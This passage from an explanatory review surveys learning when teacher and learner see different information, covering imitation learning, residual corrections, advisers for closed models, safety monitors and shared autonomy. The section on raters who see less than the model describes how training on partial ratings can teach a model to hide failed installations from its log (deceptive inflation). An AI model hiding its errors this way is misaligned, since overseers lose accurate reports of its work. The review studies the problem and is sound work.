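where α controls how quickly the weight on imitation falls. At the two doors, the second copy is split evenly while the teacher is certain, which makes d about 0.69. If α is 10, the weight on imitation is only about 0.001, so the learner depends on trial and error and can discover that looking pays. Once it has looked, the second copy can predict the teacher, the weight rises to nearly 1, and the learner copies the teacher through the safe door.

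In one test, Weihs and colleagues gave the learner a choice between a door that opened with a code, worth 1 point, and several unlocked doors. One unlocked door was worth 2 points and each of the others was worth −2. The teacher knew which unlocked door was worth 2 points, so it never used the code. Imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning scored 0 because it never found the code, and ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible for a learner that doesn't know which unlocked door to choose. Imitating first and switching to rewards later did not solve the problem, because the learner had to unlearn opening the unlocked doors.

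The results were more mixed in simulated homes. When agents had to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning, 76.7% for imitation and 78.2% for a fixed mixture. When they had to find a type of object, reinforcement learning did slightly better than ADVISOR, succeeding 31.6% of the time compared with 29.9%. But ADVISOR learned faster, with a success rate of 22.7% after a tenth of the training, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning.

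Warrington and colleagues instead adjust the expert repeatedly so that a learner who imitates it will score better. In the grid with the button, the expert learns to press the button even though it already knows the answer, and the learner copies this. The method reached the best possible score for the learner in both grids and avoided the collisions in the driving test. It was slower than plain copying, and it needs an expert that engineers can retrain, such as a program in a simulator. With a doctor, the nearest equivalent would be to ask for decisions based on the chart alone. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) similarly penalises the expert for entering situations where the learner struggles to infer the expert's actions.

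A milder version limits how much the teacher can use its extra knowledge. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), which trains language-model agents using an AI teacher with privileged information, describes a trade-off in which a teacher that knows more performs better but may be harder for the student to follow. The paper therefore analyses a teacher that stays as close as possible to the fully informed one while remaining within a set distance of what an uninformed expert would do.

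Warrington and colleagues prove that copying an unadjusted expert gives the best possible policy if the learner can reproduce the expert's actions exactly from its own information, but they consider this condition unlikely to hold in practice. In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study experts who score higher than anyone could without their information. They set out conditions that such an expert must meet before a learner can find its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. The expert at the two doors would not meet these conditions because it never mentions the window. For such cases, Walsman and colleagues offer a method that also uses rewards, which did better than several strong alternatives in simulated grids and first-person game environments.

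An organisation that knows which variables influence which can sometimes check in advance whether imitation is possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of learning to drive from video that does not record the horns the drivers heard. The paper's algorithm uses a causal diagram to determine whether the learner can imitate the demonstrator and, if so, how it should choose each action.

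### Robots that learn to search

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to real robots and shows that a learner can pick up one kind of searching from an expert who never searches. Its method, ASTEROID, lets the learner try a task and records the attempt. An expert who knows the hidden fact then does the same task, and the learner trains to predict the expert's actions from the record of its own attempt.

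Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors and the learner has tried door A without success. In the training cases consistent with that failure, the expert goes to B half the time and to C half the time. The learner therefore picks B or C at random, and if that fails too, it goes to the last door. Counting from the start, it needs two attempts on average, while a learner that chose at random among all three doors each time would need three.

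In the robot test, an arm had to pick up a cube without camera input, using only the positions of its joints and gripper. The expert, trained in simulation, had access to the cube's position. After a failed grasp, the robot trained by plain copying moved off course, while the ASTEROID robot tried other places. Poddar and colleagues report a 40% improvement in success over plain copying across 10 trials. The result is encouraging, but 10 trials are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

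They also simulated a robot that had to find a peg and insert it in a hole, using only a camera on its wrist. ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model that wrote short control programs as it went, succeeded about 50% of the time. With a full view, it succeeded about 65% of the time, so both the search and the task itself were difficult for it. On the robot tasks, ASTEROID needed roughly a hundredth as much practice as reinforcement learning.

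ASTEROID can search for the hidden fact only by taking actions that the expert might have taken. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the learner will remain uncertain if only other actions would reveal the fact, and they suggest adding a learned correction for such cases. In the example of the two doors, the method would try a door and remember the result, but it would never look through the window. Trying and failing is fine for a robot that grasps at an empty patch of table, but not for a car approaching a hidden child, and Poddar and colleagues warn that the searching may be unsafe.

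Another approach uses the extra information to judge the learner's actions rather than to demonstrate better ones. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), robots have additional sensors or full knowledge of the situation during training. Only the part that estimates how good an action was receives this information, while the part that chooses actions receives just what the robot will have in use. Because the robot learns from rewards, it can discover useful ways of looking that no expert has shown it. Poddar and colleagues found in the peg task that this method's success depended heavily on the quality and variety of the recorded data.

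### Raters who see less than the model

Ratings can fail because the teacher sees too little. Suppose the clinic gives its model a bedside camera, so that it can see the sign, and trains it on ratings from an administrator who reads only the charts. The administrator has to give the same rating for treating a profile A patient whether or not the patient has the sign, so the ratings don't encourage the model to use it. If the administrator slightly prefers treatment, the model will treat everyone and get 0.70, although it could have got 0.85 by using the sign.

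The model may also learn to manage what the rater sees. Developers train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of outputs, a program learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot trains to score well on the predictions. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the people see only part of what the model did. They assume that a rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the output that seems better on average under that belief. Standard training then rewards the model for

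rated value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

where the last two terms measure how far the rater's impression is too high or too low. Suppose the policy that gets the best ratings is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the best ratings. The top-rated policy has a lower true value and a higher rated value, so compared with the best policy, it must increase the overestimate, reduce the underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the model looks more successful than it is. They call the second *overjustification*, meaning that the model gives up some real value to prove that it is doing well.

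The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that raters don't know the model's policy. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the model behaves could give correct ratings without seeing anything, but no such rater exists.

### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, a model installs graphics drivers and then a second package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. Installing both is worth 11 points, and installing only the drivers is worth 1. A failed second installation is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the model has hidden it.

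Suppose the second installation works half the time. When the log doesn't mention it, the rater thinks it equally likely that the model hid a failure and that it never tried. The rater therefore values a hidden failure at −2, the average of −5 and 1.

| What the model does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the second package, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second package, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
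| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on these ratings teaches the model to hide its errors. Showing them would get higher ratings only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a log with no error messages meant a hidden failure.

Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. If the second installation works only 10% of the time, the model should stop after installing the drivers. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4. The same rater would value trying the installation openly at −2.5, which is its true value. The model therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because doing so shows the rater that no failure is hidden. When the chance of success is below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard training to the best policy.

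### Modelling what the rater believed

Lang and colleagues propose a fix for cases where the developer knows what the rater believed after seeing each log. The training program looks for true values that, combined with those beliefs, would explain the ratings. They tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of the installation problem where standard training had failed, and it found the best policy in three.

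It still hid errors in the case shown in the table. When the second installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the model had switched off error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of these two kinds of success. A program could wrongly assign an extremely high value to success with the messages switched off, and no number of further ratings would correct the mistake. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

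The repair also depends on knowing each rater's beliefs, which differ between people. If the ratings leave no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values. But nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex task, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter to them.

Their own experiments used toy problems and a simulated rater. For evidence from actual language models, they cite two 2024 studies, by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged from training where the evaluators had a partial view or limited time. These two limits differ somewhat, because longer review could help a rater who runs out of time but not one who lacks access.

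A developer can avoid modelling raters' beliefs by paying for some ratings from people who see everything and combining them with cheaper ratings from people who see only the log. In the installation example, the people who see everything could test whether the second package works. Raters could also question the model about what they did not see, but this would help only if they could get truthful answers, which Lang and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

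## Adding a learned correction to an engineered controller or closed model

A model that copies an expert loses the information only the expert could see. An engineered controller can keep running after training ends, so an organisation can often avoid this loss by leaving the controller unchanged and training a second component to adjust its output. This also works for a closed model, because the method needs access only to the model's output.

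### How a residual correction works

Suppose a controller decides how much coolant a plant adds to a reactor each minute. If the controller's output is 8 litres and the learned correction is +1, the plant adds 9. In symbols, the executed action is

u = π_H(controller's input) + π_θ(learner's input)

where π_H is the controller and π_θ is the correction. When the correction improves by trial and error, the method is *residual reinforcement learning*. Each training step has five parts.

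1. The controller computes an action from its own input.
2. The learner computes a correction from its input, with some random noise so that it tries new actions.
3. The system carries out the sum of the two.
4. The training program stores the learner's input, the correction, the result and the reward.
5. The program uses the stored steps to adjust the correction. It never changes the controller.

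*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) explains why this needs no special learning algorithm. The learner can treat the controller as part of the machine it operates, so a correction of +1 has whatever effect "the controller's action plus 1" has. The learner never has to calculate how changing the controller's code would change its output.

A random correction would make a working controller worse from the start. Silver and colleagues therefore set the last layer of the network to zero, so that every correction starts at zero and the system at first behaves exactly as before. The learner also trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how good each action is, and a correction that relies on a poor critic can still make a good controller worse. They trained the critic alone before changing the correction, but performance still dipped early in training. Training the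 critic alone for longer made the dip smaller.

Engineers can also limit the size of the correction. With a limit of 3 litres, the network can only change the controller's 8 litres to an amount between 5 and 11, however badly it fails. This limits each action but not the consequences. A reactor that gets 3 litres too few every minute is 180 litres short after an hour. A tight limit also blocks large corrections when the system needs them. Penalising large corrections during training instead makes them less common but doesn't rule them out.

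### The first robots and simulations

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test on a real robot arm, which had to lower a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. The hand-written controller used only the robot's own state. The learner also received the vertical force on the gripper and the positions and angles of the blocks, estimated from a camera. When the standing blocks were straight, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials with or without the learned correction. When the researchers rotated the blocks by up to 20 degrees, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the corrected controller in 15. In about three hours of practice, the arm had learned to nudge the blocks into line, which is very hard to program by hand.

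The extra information probably mattered, because the learner could hardly have aligned the blocks without receiving their angles. But Johannink and colleagues did not train a correction without the camera for comparison. In another test, the correction learned to cancel a constant error they had added to the controller's commands, which shows that practice can also improve a controller.

Silver and colleagues tested the idea on six simulated tasks in the same year. Five of them measured success rates.

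| Task | Weakness of the controller | Controller alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a target | Planned too coarsely | about 50% | about 100% |
| Push a slippery cube | Expected five times more friction | about 45% | about 100% |
| Pick up and place a cube | Overshot and oscillated | about 50% | about 100% |
| Drag a cube with a hook | Noisy position readings | about 15% | about 80% |
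| Drag varied objects past bumps | Designed for a plain cube and a flat table | about 55% | just under 80% |

In the sixth task, the controller was itself a planner that had learned from data, and the correction improved that too.

In these simulations, the controller and the learner had the same kinds of reading, except that the learner also used the previous reading in the noisy task. In the last task in the table, neither received any information about the bumps or the objects' shapes, but the learner found movements that worked for most of them. The gains therefore came mainly from better use of shared information. The controller was still essential in both hook tasks. A learner trained without it never got the gripper to touch the hook in the bumpy task and never reached a useful success rate in the noisy one.

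### Recent robots

Newer systems deliberately give the two parts different inputs. In *SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026), a robot inserts small plugs into sockets. Its controller, which learned in simulation, receives the positions of the robot's joints and gripper and an estimate of the socket's position. The researchers added an error of up to 1 millimetre to this estimate in each horizontal direction. The correction receives two camera images, the forces on the gripper and the controller's action, but not the faulty estimate. The images can show details that the position estimate cannot, such as that a USB plug fits only one way round.

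After half an hour of practice on each of ten tasks, the robot succeeded 95–100% of the time, a relative improvement of 38.4% over the controller alone. Guo and colleagues also trained a correction without camera images, and it performed worse when estimates were wrong or sockets were displaced. This comparison is better evidence than the block experiment that the new information helped.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a human operator to help train the correction. The controller is a network trained on 20 human demonstrations and then kept fixed. While the correction trains, the operator takes over whenever the robot is about to fail. If the controller would have moved the robot 2 millimetres to the left and the operator moves it 5, the correction learns to add 3. The program also penalises the three actions before a takeover, since they probably led to the problem.

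| Task | Controller, 20 demonstrations | Controller, 100 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations plus correction | Whole task learned with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a peg, hard | 28% | 60% | 96% | 94% |
| Fit a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| Route a cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 88% | 0% |
| Route a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 100% | 0% |

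The correction had the same cameras as the controller, so most of this improvement again comes from skill. Practice had a limit in the cable task, where success stopped at 88%. With two cameras, neither the controller nor the correction could see the obstacle while the robot routed the cable around it. Adding a third camera that showed the obstacle raised success to 100%.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on the easy peg task. Without the zero start, the robot still reached 100% success, but took 16 minutes instead of 8. Without direct learning from the operator's movements, it reached only 20% in half an hour. The quality of the underlying controller matters too. In *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025), a correction learned faster and performed better in the end when the controller had trained for 3,000 steps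 instead of 100.

A learned model can also correct the input to an engineered model. *The Tutor-Pupil Augmentation* (Biparva, Schoukens and Materassi, 2026) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which calculates pressure from temperature and volume and assumes that gas particles take up no space. The learned component adjusts the temperature and volume before they go into the formula. An engineer can read the correction in familiar units, and the answer is always one the trusted formula gives for some input.

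### Removing the controller after training

Some organisations would prefer not to run two systems indefinitely. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) uses the controller as temporary support. At each step, either the controller or the learner acts, and the program never adds their actions together. The learner acts if its critic rates its action clearly higher than any earlier one in the same run. Otherwise, it acts with a probability that rises over training until the controller no longer acts at all.

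In a simulated underwater task, the controller always reached its target but crossed a contaminated zone on the way. The network that replaced it reached the target more than 99% of the time and almost completely avoided the zone. In a second task, a robot had to collect a moving treasure and then reach a goal. The controller always reached the goal but collected the treasure only 17% of the time. The replacement collected it more than 99% of the time but reached the goal in only 94% or 85% of runs, depending on the learning algorithm. Ordinary residual corrections did worse, at 76% and 67%. The original controller would still be better for a plant that must reach a safe state every time.

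Bolychev and colleagues prove that, while the controller is still available, a long enough run is as reliable as the controller, because the learner eventually stops interrupting it. Once the controller is removed, the guarantee weakens as the network's path strays further from the one it would have taken with the controller's help. In both tasks, the controller and the network received the same information. If the controller had used a sensor that the network lacked, removing the controller would also have removed that sensor's information.

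### When the controller uses a signal the correction cannot see

Residual learning can also go wrong while the controller is still running. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual method assumes the controller's action can be determined from the learner's own input. This is false for many modern robot controllers, which choose actions partly at random. It is also false for a controller that uses a sensor the learner lacks, because that controller's actions look random to the learner.

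Suppose the coolant controller reads a thermometer and the learner doesn't. The reactor is equally often cool, warm and hot, and the penalty for an error grows with its square, so the learner's best correction is the average of the corrections the reactor needs in those three states.

| Reactor | Litres needed | Controller alone | Correction that sees neither the thermometer nor the controller's output | Correction that sees the controller's output | Correction that sees the thermometer |
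|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Warm | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Hot | 14 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Without the thermometer or the controller's output, the learner can only add 2 litres every time. That lowers the average squared error from 14.7 to 10.7, but increases the error when the reactor is cool. If the learner receives the controller's output, it can subtract 2 litres when the output is 4 and add 4 when it is 8, which lowers the average squared error to 2.7. The output plays the same role here as the doctor's intended action did in the clinic.

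The remaining error arises because the controller outputs 8 litres for both warm and hot reactors, so no amount of training on that output will separate them. The learner would need the thermometer reading to tell them apart. The correction also depends on the controller staying the same. If engineers retuned the controller to add 8 litres to a cool reactor, the old correction would raise this to 12 when the reactor needs 2. Closed models carry the same risk if their suppliers update them without notice.

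It also matters which part of the learner receives the controller's output. Dodeja and colleagues had the critic score the total action but gave the correction only the ordinary input. Their full method, which also concentrates the learner's practice on situations where the controller is uncertain, did better than rival methods on most of their simulated tasks and about as well on the others. With one kind of controller, the change to the critic alone improved on the controller in only one task out of three. Scoring the total suits a controller whose randomness carries no information, because then only the total affects the result. But if only the controller can read the thermometer, a total of 8 litres is 6 too many for a cool reactor and 2 too few for a warm one, and a critic given only the total can't distinguish the two cases. Both the critic and the correction need the controller's output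 as a separate input. *SPARR* and *Res-HIL* both give it to the correction.

### Training an adviser for a closed language model

A closed language model outputs text, so a correction can't be added to its output as a number. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small open model to write advice for the closed model. The adviser reads the task and writes a few sentences, the closed model reads the task and the advice and answers, and a program scores the answer. Training on this score updates only the adviser. The method, called Advisor Models, is unrelated to the ADVISOR method for imitation learning.

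The clearest gains came from preferences that nobody had written down. In one test, the closed model, GPT-4o mini, wrote reviews for named users who each preferred a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words. The score was

1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length)

Neither model received the preferences, but the adviser could learn them from the scores. For a user who wanted 10 words, it recommended 500–600 at the start of training and 8–10 by the end. The average score rose from about 0.47 to 0.96, while a program that searched for one good fixed prompt achieved no clear improvement. With 100 users, the closed model scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with a fixed prompt that listed everybody's preference, and 0.85 with an adviser.

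In these tests, the adviser's instructions told it to think about length. Without that hint, it reached 0.75 in the same training time and needed about six times as much training to match the original result.

Gains were less consistent when the closed model needed help with reasoning. The adviser raised the score for translating Kalamang, a language with very little written material, from 28.1 to 43.7, measured by similarity to a reference translation. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 62% to 65%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that advice works best when it supplies specialised knowledge that the closed model lacks. The tested models are well behind those of late 2026. A stronger model may not need help with a translation, but it still can't determine how long a review somebody wants without some evidence.

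An adviser can also work with a closed model that it did not train with, because its advice is in ordinary language. The review adviser trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 0.43 to 0.84. An organisation can therefore train an adviser with a cheap model and use it with an expensive one, though the gain is usually largest for the model used in training.

On the reasoning tasks, the adviser often solved the problem itself instead of advising. It wrote out full solutions to the mathematics and tax problems, which the closed model repeated with few changes, and it offered several complete versions of translations to choose from. Asawa and colleagues call this *over-advising*, and suggest either instructing the adviser not to give full solutions or deleting answers from its advice. They don't think it is always a fault, since the closed model can still handle other kinds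 of task. An organisation that wants the two models to complement each other should still test the adviser alone, because if it does as well as the pair, the closed model is adding nothing to that task.

Advice has no equivalent of a 3-litre limit, because one wrong sentence can change the whole answer. For the mathematics and tax problems, Asawa and colleagues had the closed model write a first attempt, which the adviser read before commenting. The adviser therefore sees the closed model's output, as in the coolant example, and the closed model has its own answer to fall back on. In other tests, an adviser trained only on review lengths did not significantly lower the closed model's accuracy in mathematics. The model therefore seems able to ignore clearly irrelevant advice, though advice that is relevant but wrong is probably harder to ignore.

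### Switching back to a verified controller

A bad correction to a machine can do damage within seconds. The *Simplex architecture* limits that damage with three components: an advanced controller that may contain learned parts, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The advanced controller normally runs the machine. If the machine is about to reach a state where the verified controller could no longer keep it safe, the monitor switches to the verified controller.

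The difficult part is timing the switch to the verified controller. Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at 10 metres per second and the verified controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The cart needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. But if the monitor waits until the wall is 10 metres away, it could switch too late. If it checks every tenth of a second, and the advanced controller can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the cart could travel 1.01 metres before the next check and reach 10.2 metres per second. It would then need 10.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when the wall is about 11.4 metres away.

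This protects the cart against any mistake in the learned part, even one nobody foresaw, but only if the monitor has the information it needs. On ice, the brakes might slow the cart at only 2 metres per second squared, so it would need 25 metres to stop. A monitor that can't detect ice would switch much too late. Missing information can also make a monitor intervene too often. If the learned part uses a camera and the monitor doesn't, the monitor may reject a good action because it lacks the images that justify it.

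A system can gain little from a learned correction if a safety filter intervenes often or a verified fallback controller runs most of the time. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes earlier work in which a safety filter placed after a residual correction was active up to about 70% of the time on complex robot arms. In the paper's newer method, the learner adjusts the controller's settings within a permitted range instead of adding forces directly. An organisation that uses a fallback should record how often it takes over.

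### Limiting the cost of a wrong prediction

A monitor can help only while someone can still prevent the harm, and some decisions, such as a purchase, are final. Computer scientists study such final decisions under the name *algorithms with predictions*, looking for rules that do well when a prediction is right and keep the loss within a known limit when it is wrong.

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which costs at most 199 and less than twice as much as the best choice in hindsight. This cautious rule is the existing system, and a learned model forecasts whether the season will last at least 100 days.

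A skier who trusts the forecast completely risks a large loss. If the forecast is "long", the skier buys on the first day for 100, but the season may end that evening, when renting would have cost 1. If the forecast is "short", the skier never buys and could pay rent without limit. A safer rule uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller value means more trust. The skier buys on day 100 × λ if the forecast is "long" and on day 100 / λ if it is "short".

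With λ at 0.5 and a forecast of a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, for a total of 149. The best possible cost is 100 if the season is long and 50 if it ends on day 50. If the forecast is for a short season, the skier doesn't buy until day 200, so a season that lasts at least that long costs 199 + 100 = 299 instead of 100.

The cost is at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right (*consistency*), and at most 1 + 1/λ times the lowest possible cost however wrong the forecast is (*robustness*). With λ at 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3.

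| λ | Day of purchase if the forecast is "long" | Total cost | Best possible if the season is long | Best possible if it ends that day | Limit if the forecast is right | Limit in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 199 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 149 | 100 | 50 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 109 | 100 | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

At λ = 1 the skier ignores the forecast. Trusting the forecast more improves the first limit and worsens the second. Choosing the size limit on a residual correction involves a similar tradeoff, since a larger limit allows more improvement when the correction is right and more harm when it is wrong.

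These guarantees hold even if the skier doesn't know how often the forecast is right, but knowing this helps in choosing λ. Suppose that after a forecast of "long", the season either is long or ends on day 50. Compared with the cautious rule, a λ of 0.5 saves 50 if the season is long and loses 99 if it ends on day 50. It therefore lowers the average cost only if more than 99 / 149, or about 66%, of "long" forecasts are right.

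## Sharing control with a person whose goal is hidden

An engineered controller pursues the same target every time, so engineers can train a correction towards that target. A person may want something different each time, and often nobody else knows what. In *shared autonomy*, a person and a learned model steer the same machine. The person, or *pilot*, knows the goal, and the model, or *copilot*, is usually better at controlling the movement. Like a doctor's intended action, the pilot's commands reveal information that the model doesn't have, but they may arrive 50 times a second. The pilot also watches the effect of each command and adjusts the next.

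### Guessing the goal or learning from the commands

Some copilots infer the pilot's goal and then help the pilot reach it. Suppose a spacecraft can land at a left or a right site, and the pilot is equally likely at first to want either one. A pilot heading for the left site steers left 80% of the time, and a pilot heading for the right site does so 30% of the time. After one command to steer left, the chance that the pilot wants the left site is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%. After three in a row, it is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³) = 95%.

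This calculation needs a complete list of goals and a model of how the pilot behaves under each, and either can be wrong. For example, a novice who steers left only to stop the craft from tipping over gives the same evidence as one who wants the left site. Schaff and Walter (2020) add in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* that the pilot often has to get close to the goal before a program can infer it, which leaves less time to help.

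A copilot can also work without a list of goals. It takes the pilot's raw commands as input and learns by trial and error which actions lead to success given those commands. Reddy and colleagues compared the approaches using a simulated pilot with slow reactions. Inferring the goal worked best, because the model of the pilot was roughly right. Using a network that had learned to predict the goal from past commands also worked better than using raw commands. They still used raw commands in most experiments, because this required the fewest assumptions about the pilot.

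### Choosing an acceptable action close to the command

Reddy and colleagues' copilot learns from a reward with two parts:

total reward = general reward + private feedback

A programmer writes the general reward in advance to cover what any pilot would want. In the lander game, it penalises speed and tilt. The private feedback depends on the pilot's goal. The copilot has no formula for this feedback and receives only a signal, such as a button press at the end of a flight to report success. This split lets the copilot practise in simulation before it takes up a real pilot's time.

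The copilot's input is the state of the craft plus the pilot's current command. From these, a network estimates Q, the total future reward to expect from each possible action. Always taking the action with the highest Q would often ignore the pilot, and people steer badly when they cannot see the effects of their own commands. The copilot therefore considers every action that is good enough, and takes the one most similar to the command. An action a is good enough if

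Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) × (Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the copilot tolerates.

The lander can steer left, right or not at all, with its main engine on or off. Suppose it is falling fast and the pilot commands "left, engine off". The calculation below uses invented values for Q.

| Action | Q | Q − Q_min | Parts that match the command |
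|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Left, engine on | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| Right, engine on | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| No steering, engine off | −6 | 4 | 1 |
| Right, engine off | −8 | 2 | 1 |
| Left, engine off (the command) | −10 | 0 | 2 |

If α is 0.6, an action needs at least 0.4 × 20 = 8 in the third column, so only the three actions with the engine on qualify. The closest to the command is "left, engine on", so the copilot keeps the pilot's direction and fires the engine. If α is 0.1, the cut-off is 18 and the copilot also overrides the steering. If α is 1, every action qualifies, so the copilot leaves the command unchanged and the craft keeps falling.

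Subtracting Q_min keeps the rule working when all the values are negative. Without the subtraction, if the best action were worth −10, the 40% threshold would be −4, which no action would reach.

### The lander and the drone

In the lander game, the pilot could see two flags marking the landing site. The copilot received the craft's position, speed and angle, but not the site's location. Twelve people flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot, with α at 0.6. With the copilot, they landed at the site significantly more often and crashed significantly less often.

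The pilot and copilot together also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, which found the site in under 3% of simulated flights. But they crashed more often than the copilot alone. The experiment therefore shows complementarity in landing successfully but not in avoiding crashes. Reddy and colleagues had strengthened the craft's legs because the standard game was too hard for people.

In the drone experiment mentioned earlier, four people flew a real drone and had to land it on a pad, facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. Like the pilot, the copilot had private information, because it received exact positions from a motion-capture system in the room, while the pilot could see only through the drone's camera. The pilots rarely reached the pad within the 30 seconds allowed when they flew alone, but they reached it consistently with the copilot.

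The drone pilots tended to turn the camera towards the object first and then leave the flying to the copilot. The settings encouraged this, because α was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the pilot and copilot took turns more than they blended their actions. Reddy and colleagues describe the evidence from four people as mainly anecdotal.

### Helping without knowing the goal

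Because Reddy and colleagues' copilot learns from private feedback, it needs more training for each new task. Schaff and Walter's copilot learns nothing about the goal. It adds a correction to the pilot's command, as residual learning does with a fixed controller. Training minimizes the average correction while keeping the general reward above a set minimum. If training didn't keep corrections small, the copilot could avoid every crash by cancelling all commands and keeping the vehicle still.

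Sixteen people tried this copilot in the lander game and landed successfully about 90% of the time. They did much worse with a placebo that changed nothing. The same copilot also helped them fly to a floating target, which sometimes took them to parts of the screen they had no reason to visit when landing. Results were weaker in a simulated drone with more complex controls. Of 16 people, 7 reached the target significantly more often with help, and 11 crashed significantly less. The copilot often overrode commands to steady the drone, and more flights ran out of time.

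McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, let the copilot override the pilot's command only when the copilot's action would be better for every possible goal. For each goal, the program scores +1 if the copilot's action has the higher expected value and −1 if the pilot's does, then averages the scores. Suppose there are nine possible landing sites and the copilot's action is better for eight of them. The average is (8 − 1) / 9 = 0.78, and the pilot's command stands, because the pilot may be heading for the ninth. An average of 1 triggers an override, for example when the pilot is about to flip the craft over, which is bad wherever the pilot wants to land.

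Eight people flew the lander alone, with this selective copilot, and with a copilot that adjusted every command. The copilots had learned from expert flights with all information about the goal removed.

| Who steers | Landed at the site | Crashed | Landed elsewhere | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Pilot with constant copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
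| Pilot with selective copilot | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The constant copilot prevented the most crashes, but more than a quarter of its flights ended in the wrong place or never landed. Wrong guesses about the goal would produce this pattern. They probably also explain why, in a test with a simulated robot arm, an expert program hit 18.8 targets a minute both alone and with the selective copilot, but none with the constant one.

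McMahan and colleagues prove that the selective copilot does not make a near-perfect pilot worse, and that with a very poor pilot the pair does at least as well as the copilot would alone. Most people's skill falls between these two cases. The method also computes each action's value as if an expert would fly afterward, so it may allow a command from which only an expert could recover.

### Commands from brain signals

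Shared autonomy could be especially useful to people who can send only weak or noisy commands. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested it with four people, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity, and a program translated the signals into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. In the arm task, the person knew which block to move and where to put it, while the AI copilot had a camera that showed the blocks and the marked targets.

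When moving a single block, the paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 attempts alone and in 10 of 32 with the copilot. The other three participants together had 25 successes in 80 attempts alone and 63 with the copilot. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed participant finished a longer task with four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish it without the copilot. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, in the cursor task, the copilot raised the rate of hitting targets by a factor of 3.9 for the paralysed participant and 2.1 on average for the others.

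The gains are large but come from very few people. Lee and colleagues also tried the system for a day with two other paralysed people, but stopped because these participants' attempted leg movements did not produce clear enough signals. The results therefore apply to people whose signals a program can already decode to some extent.

The copilot also did part of the task itself, picking up or putting down a block whenever the arm came within about 2.5 centimetres of an available block or target. In some early trials, it also used the direction of movement to infer which block or target the person wanted. That version once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to release a block over a target that the arm had reached.

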